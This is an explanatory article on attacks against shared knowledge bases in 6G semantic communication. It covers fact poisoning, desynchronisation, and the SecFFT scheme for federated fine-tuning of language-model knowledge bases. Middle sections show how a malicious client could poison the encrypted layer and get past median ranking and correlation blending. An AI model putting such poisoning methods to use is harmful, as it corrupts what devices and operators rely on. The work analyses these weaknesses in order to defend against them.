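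Version checks could also let an attacker block an agent's work. If the sales agent needs 20 seconds to draft a quote and somebody changes the price every 10 seconds, the store will reject every attempt, and the firm will pay for each one. Locking the price during drafting would prevent this, but an attacker could then take the lock and hold it. Limiting how often one account may change a record, and how long it may hold a lock, would reduce both problems. The limits would have to be loose enough for honest agents whose data change every few seconds.

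## Shared knowledge in semantic communication

In semantic communication, each device usually interprets messages with its own copy of the shared knowledge, and no central store checks these copies. A central memory, by contrast, can reject an agent's note if the record behind it has changed. The sender saves bandwidth by transmitting only what the receiver can't infer from the shared knowledge, so an error in either copy can change what a message means, even if every bit arrives correctly.

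Engineers are developing semantic communication mainly for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. In a driving system described by Guo and colleagues, each vehicle keeps private knowledge bases of its past routes and locations. A server near the road holds shared ones, such as city maps and the trained models that encode and decode messages.

### One message and two copies

Early systems, such as DeepSC for text and DeepJSCC for images, train two neural networks together. One turns the text or image into a signal, and the other turns the received signal back into text or an image. The shared knowledge is in the networks' parameters. Later designs add an explicit knowledge base, such as a knowledge graph, according to Zhang and colleagues' February 2026 survey of the field's security.

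Let x be what the sender wants to convey, and let S_1 and S_2 be the sender's and receiver's copies of the knowledge base. The message then goes through three steps:

z = f(x, S_1), y = hz + n, x̂ = g(y, S_2).

The encoder f uses S_1 to turn x into the signal z. The channel scales z by a factor h and adds noise n, and the decoder g uses S_2 to turn the received signal y into x̂, its reconstruction of x. On a perfect channel, h is 1 and n is 0, so x̂ = g(f(x, S_1), S_2), which still depends on both copies.

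The encoder leaves out whatever its own copy of the knowledge base predicts. Suppose a sensor at a plant sees that valve 12 is stuck open and tank 3 is filling. If the sensor's and the control room's copies both contain "valve 12 feeds tank 3", the encoder can leave out the tank, because the control room will infer it. The table shows what happens if an attacker changes this fact to "valve 12 feeds tank 4" in one copy or both.

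| Valve 12 feeds (sender's copy) | Valve 12 feeds (receiver's copy) | Sender sees | Message | Receiver concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 3 | Tank 3 | Valve open, tank 3 filling | Valve 12 open | Tank 3 is filling |
| Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Valve open, tank 3 filling | Valve 12 open | Tank 4 is filling (wrong) |
| Tank 4 | Tank 4 | Valve open, tank 3 filling | Valve 12 open, tank 3 filling | Tank 3 is filling |
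| Tank 4 | Tank 4 | Valve open | Valve 12 open | Tank 4 is filling (wrong) |

If the attacker poisons only the receiver's copy of the knowledge base, the sender leaves out the tank because it wrongly assumes the control room can infer it. If the attacker poisons both copies, the sender sees a tank that its own copy didn't predict, so it mentions the tank. The false fact then does harm only if the sender can't see the tank.

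Ordinary network monitoring would not detect the wrong conclusions. Zhang and colleagues point out that packet delivery and bit error rates can stay within normal limits while the meaning degrades. They recommend measuring whether the receiver completes its task correctly, which here would mean checking whether the control room shut off the right tank.

### How the copies go wrong

Guo and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks into the cloud or roadside servers that store a knowledge base and inserts false facts. An attacker can also poison a knowledge base without breaking in, for example by sending a false GPS signal that puts wrong locations into a vehicle's private knowledge base. If the vehicle shares what it has learned, the error can spread to the shared knowledge base.

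A desynchronisation attack needs no false facts. Suppose workers reconnect valve 12 to tank 4, and the operator sends out a correct update. An attacker blocks or delays the update to the control room, or alters the version it receives. The sensor's updated copy implies that tank 4 will fill, so the sensor again sends only "valve 12 open", but the control room infers from its old copy that tank 3 is filling.

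Drift can cause the same mistake without an attacker, and Guo and colleagues list such mismatches as a separate threat. One remedy is a *semantic relay*, a node between the two devices that translates messages for a receiver whose knowledge differs from the sender's. The relay must store a lot of background knowledge, possibly including private details about both devices. An attacker who controls the relay can read that knowledge or change the translation. Guo and colleagues found no work on defending against malicious relays.

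The receiver can also request more detail when it has trouble interpreting a message. This helps if the decoder produces nonsense, but not in the plant, where "tank 4 is filling" is a sensible message and the control room has no reason to request more. An attacker who can alter these requests can make the sender transmit too much or too little.

Zhang and colleagues describe desynchronisation in more detail than Guo and colleagues, who had called it unexplored in 2024. The attacker exploits delayed updates, incomplete synchronisation or mismatched versions, so that two receivers interpret the same signal differently. Zhang and colleagues also list defences, such as authenticating updates and separating common knowledge from private knowledge. But they describe the threat only qualitatively and don't estimate how often such an attack would succeed. They ask for benchmarks that include desynchronised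 knowledge bases, which would allow the success rate to be measured.

### False facts in simulated 6G networks

The effects of poisoning have been measured, but only in simulations. In *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G*, Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues used MATLAB to simulate a network that sends speech. The sender and receiver shared a knowledge graph of 12,450 things and 48,200 facts about how they are related. The attacker, who controlled a server that distributed the graph, falsified 15% of the facts, or about 7,230.

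The simulated attacker also made small changes to the input before encoding and distorted the rewards that a learning algorithm used to route messages. The table shows the combined effect of the attacks on three kinds of channel. PESQ is a standard measure of how good speech sounds compared with the original, and scores below 2.5 count as unacceptable in the study. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) is higher when the output is closer to the original.

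| Channel | Bit error rate, before and after | PESQ, before and after | SDR in decibels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2, 1.8 | 24.5, 11.2 |
| Reflected signals only | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9, 1.3 | 19.8, 7.4 |
| Reflected signals and a direct path | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.1, 2.1 | 22.3, 14.6 |

Speech became unacceptable on every channel. The study's text gives the largest loss in SDR as 12.4 decibels, but its figures show a loss of 13.3 decibels with random noise only.

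These results don't show the effect of false facts alone, because the other attacks were running at the same time. Bit errors also rose by a factor of about 100 or more, so the simulation doesn't isolate the case where the meaning is wrong even though every bit is right. PESQ and SDR are poor measures of meaning. If a decoder clearly output "tank 4" when the speaker had said "tank 3", both scores would probably fall only slightly.

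Tests of defences suggest that the false facts caused a small part of the damage to speech quality. On the channel with reflected signals, a filter for false facts alone raised PESQ from 1.3 to 1.4. Adding the filter to a general attack detector and a network that repairs damaged signals raised PESQ from 2.8 to 3.0. These gains give only a rough idea of the false facts' effect, since the filter missed some of them.

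The filter first applies fixed rules, such as rejecting any fact with a confidence score of 0.85 or less. A neural network then looks for facts that don't fit the structure of the graph. Tahenni and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.3%, though elsewhere they call this figure an F1 score. When the attacker knew the rule and gave false facts a confidence of 0.87, the rate fell to 79.3%. If both rates are shares of false facts caught, about 410 of the 7,230 would remain in the first case and about 1,500 in the second.

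The filter can also cause desynchronisation. If each device filters its own copy and they wrongly remove different true facts, the copies will no longer match, even though the attacker gave the devices the same poisoned graph. A central filter would avoid this but would give attackers a single target.

Falsifying 15% of a graph is also easy to detect. An operator who compared 20 random facts with trusted records would have a 96% chance of finding a false one (1 − 0.85²⁰). If the attacker had changed only the fact about valve 12, the chance would be 20/48,200, or about 0.04%. A real attacker would probably prefer to change a few well-chosen facts, but the simulation did not test this strategy.

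With all its defences running, the system brought PESQ back to 3.2 on the channel with reflected signals. Tahenni and colleagues also derived a guaranteed minimum PESQ of about 3.1 for small changes to the input. This guarantee doesn't cover false facts and relies on an estimate, fitted to speech recordings, of how PESQ responds to errors. They left tests on real radio equipment for future work.

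### Synchronising a language model

If a language model serves as the knowledge base, its facts are spread over millions of parameters, so devices can't synchronise it by exchanging a list of changed facts. In *Synchronizing LLM-based semantic knowledge bases via secure federated fine-tuning in semantic communication*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) propose federated learning instead. Their scheme, SecFFT, is meant to keep updates private and limit poisoning.

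Each device has the same pre-trained model and adapts it with LoRA. The added parameters form two small matrices, B and A, and where the original model used a matrix W, the adapted one uses W + BA. SecFFT keeps A fixed and trains only B. One round works as follows:

1. Each client trains B on its own data. It encrypts the part of B that belongs to the model's last attention layer and leaves the other layers readable.
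2. The server authenticates each message by checking a code that the client computed with a secret key.
3. For the readable layers, the server computes the median of all the clients' values. It ranks clients by how far their values are from the median and accepts the k closest.
4. The server averages the accepted updates, including the encrypted parts, and sends the result to the clients.
5. Each client decrypts the average and blends it with its own parameters.

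The server can average numbers it can't read because SecFFT uses the Paillier cryptosystem, which is *homomorphic*: multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. To encrypt a whole number m, a client picks a random r and computes

c = g^m · r^n mod n²,

where n is the product of two secret primes, g is a public number and "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². With the unrealistically small values n = 15 and g = 16, one client might encrypt 3 as 53 and another might encrypt 4 as 214. The server multiplies 53 by 214 and divides by 225, which leaves a remainder of 92. Someone with the private key can decrypt 92 to get 7. The server has added 3 and 4 without seeing either.

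The last step is meant to protect clients from a poisoned average. A client computes

B_new = αB_avg + (1 − α)B_own, with α = max(0, ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the average and the client's own parameters. If the two are unrelated, α is close to zero and the client keeps its own version.

But this step also keeps the copies different, although the scheme is meant to synchronise them. Suppose a parameter is 1 for one client and 3 for another, the average is 2, and α is 0.6 for both. The new values are 1.6 and 2.4, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.8. The clients most different from the average have the lowest α, so they move towards it least.

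Li and colleagues tested SecFFT over ten rounds with 100 clients and RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model. It averaged 75.4 across four language-understanding tasks and three levels of difference between clients' data, compared with 76.6 for federated LoRA without SecFFT's protections. SecFFT's score was 98.4% of the unprotected one, but this ratio slightly overstates its performance because the averages include cases where neither method learned much. On one two-choice task, for example, both scored 47.3% when the clients' data differed most, which is no better than guessing.

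SecFFT also took much longer to run, mainly because of the encryption. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because devices synchronise their knowledge much less often than they send messages. They report no test in which a client sent poisoned updates, so the experiments don't show whether the defences work. The tasks were ordinary language tests, which didn't measure how well two devices interpreted each other's messages.

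### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Clients can hide their updates to prevent gradient inversion, but the server then cannot inspect them for poisoning. As a compromise, SecFFT encrypts only the last attention layer, which Li and colleagues consider the most important for meaning, and inspects the others.

The compromise leaves the most important layer uninspected. An attacker who controls a client can train the readable layers honestly and put malicious values only in the encrypted layer, so that the client's distance from the median looks normal. An honest client with unusual data could rank lower and be left out, as also happens with robust aggregation rules in ordinary federated learning.

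Even in the readable layers, the ranking doesn't necessarily exclude attackers. Li and colleagues choose k according to how many updates the server can process. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and k is 90, the server has to accept at least ten malicious clients, because only 80 are honest.

The blending step covers the encrypted layer, since clients decrypt the average before blending. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. Suppose 99 honest clients send roughly the same values u for the encrypted layer, and an attacker sends 901u. The average is (99u + 901u)/100 = 10u. Its correlation with u is 1, so α is 1 and every honest client adopts values ten times too large. A limit on the size of the decrypted average would catch this example, but a backdoor could require much smaller changes.

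SecFFT's privacy protection also has gaps. All clients share one private key, so a dishonest client who intercepts another's message can decrypt it. Li and colleagues say the authentication codes stop clients from accessing one another's updates, but these codes don't hide a message's contents. Their threat model excludes the problem by assuming that an attacker who manipulates a client can't get its keys. The readable layers could also leak private data. Li and colleagues claim that these layers don't reveal too much, based on an argument about which layers matter most, but they don't test this.

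For knowledge that people can read, Guo and colleagues suggest controlling access and recording changes on a *blockchain*, a ledger with many copies. Each new block contains a hash of the one before, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. A device could compare its map with the ledger to check whether a server had altered the map. This assumes that most of the operators who add blocks are honest and that the device can reach an up-to-date copy. The ledger would also preserve any false fact that an authorised writer added.

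The operator of a public ledger must also decide what to hide. If the operator records the facts themselves, everyone can check them, but they are no longer private. If it records only hashes, devices can confirm that their copies match without revealing the facts, but outsiders can't tell whether the facts are true.

Some designs rely on hidden knowledge for security. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which a message makes sense only to someone with the right private knowledge base, which works like a decryption key. Guo and colleagues expect eavesdropping to be harder than in ordinary networks, but warn that attackers could use general AI models to guess the missing context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the knowledge private also makes it harder to synchronise and audit. If only two devices are allowed to read a knowledge base, an outside auditor can't check it for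 false facts.

### Telling an attack from drift

A mismatch between two copies isn't enough to identify its cause. Zhang and colleagues note that models that keep learning after deployment can drift at different speeds on different devices. If the devices use SecFFT's blending step, their copies will differ even when everything works as intended, so a hash comparison would raise an alarm every time.

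Devices whose knowledge bases should be identical can check them by comparing hashes, but doing this with every message would use up much of the bandwidth that semantic communication saves. The sentence "valve 12 feeds tank 3" takes 168 bits as plain text, while a common type of hash takes 256. A 16-bit version number is shorter and would reveal a missed update, but not a change to the facts made without changing the number. Devices could compare hashes once at the start of a conversation and use version numbers after that.

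Guo and colleagues suggest another signal, the *age of information*, which is the time since the source generated the newest data the receiver has. A receiver can discard data that are too old, which curbs delays and replays, but the age limit has to allow for ordinary delays. If updates normally arrive within one minute and the limit is ten, an attacker can hold back every update for almost nine minutes without triggering an alarm. A high age may also mean only that nothing has changed recently, unless the operator regularly sends signed notices confirming this, as vehicle makers can for software updates.

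Patterns across many devices provide better evidence, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much drift is normal. Suppose 5% of 1,000 vehicles, or 50, miss an update on an ordinary day. Chance alone would make that number vary by about seven from day to day, so an attacker who blocked the update to five vehicles would not change the total noticeably.

If the five vehicles that missed the update are travelling together, their failures are not independent, because they go through the same tunnels and lose the same signals. The chance that five particular vehicles all miss an update would be about one in three million if each failed independently, so assuming independence would make the pattern look far more suspicious than it should. To judge the pattern, the operator would need records of how often nearby vehicles miss updates together.

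The problem is worse for satellites and aircraft, which can be out of contact for long periods. The survey *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* found no study on monitoring a knowledge base for drift or reconciling copies that had diverged. Without monitoring, an operator has no normal rate of drift to compare with a suspected attack.

Reconciliation can itself spread an attack. If a satellite's copy differs from the ground station's when contact resumes, the operator could replace it with the ground station's copy. This would remove any false facts planted in the satellite, but also any correct observations it had made while out of contact. Merging the two copies would keep those observations, but could bring the false facts into the ground station's copy and from there to every other satellite. Zhang and colleagues add that resynchronisation may fail if the connection loses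 messages or the devices update at different times. An attacker who can interrupt the connection could therefore keep the copies different even after the operator had noticed the mismatch.
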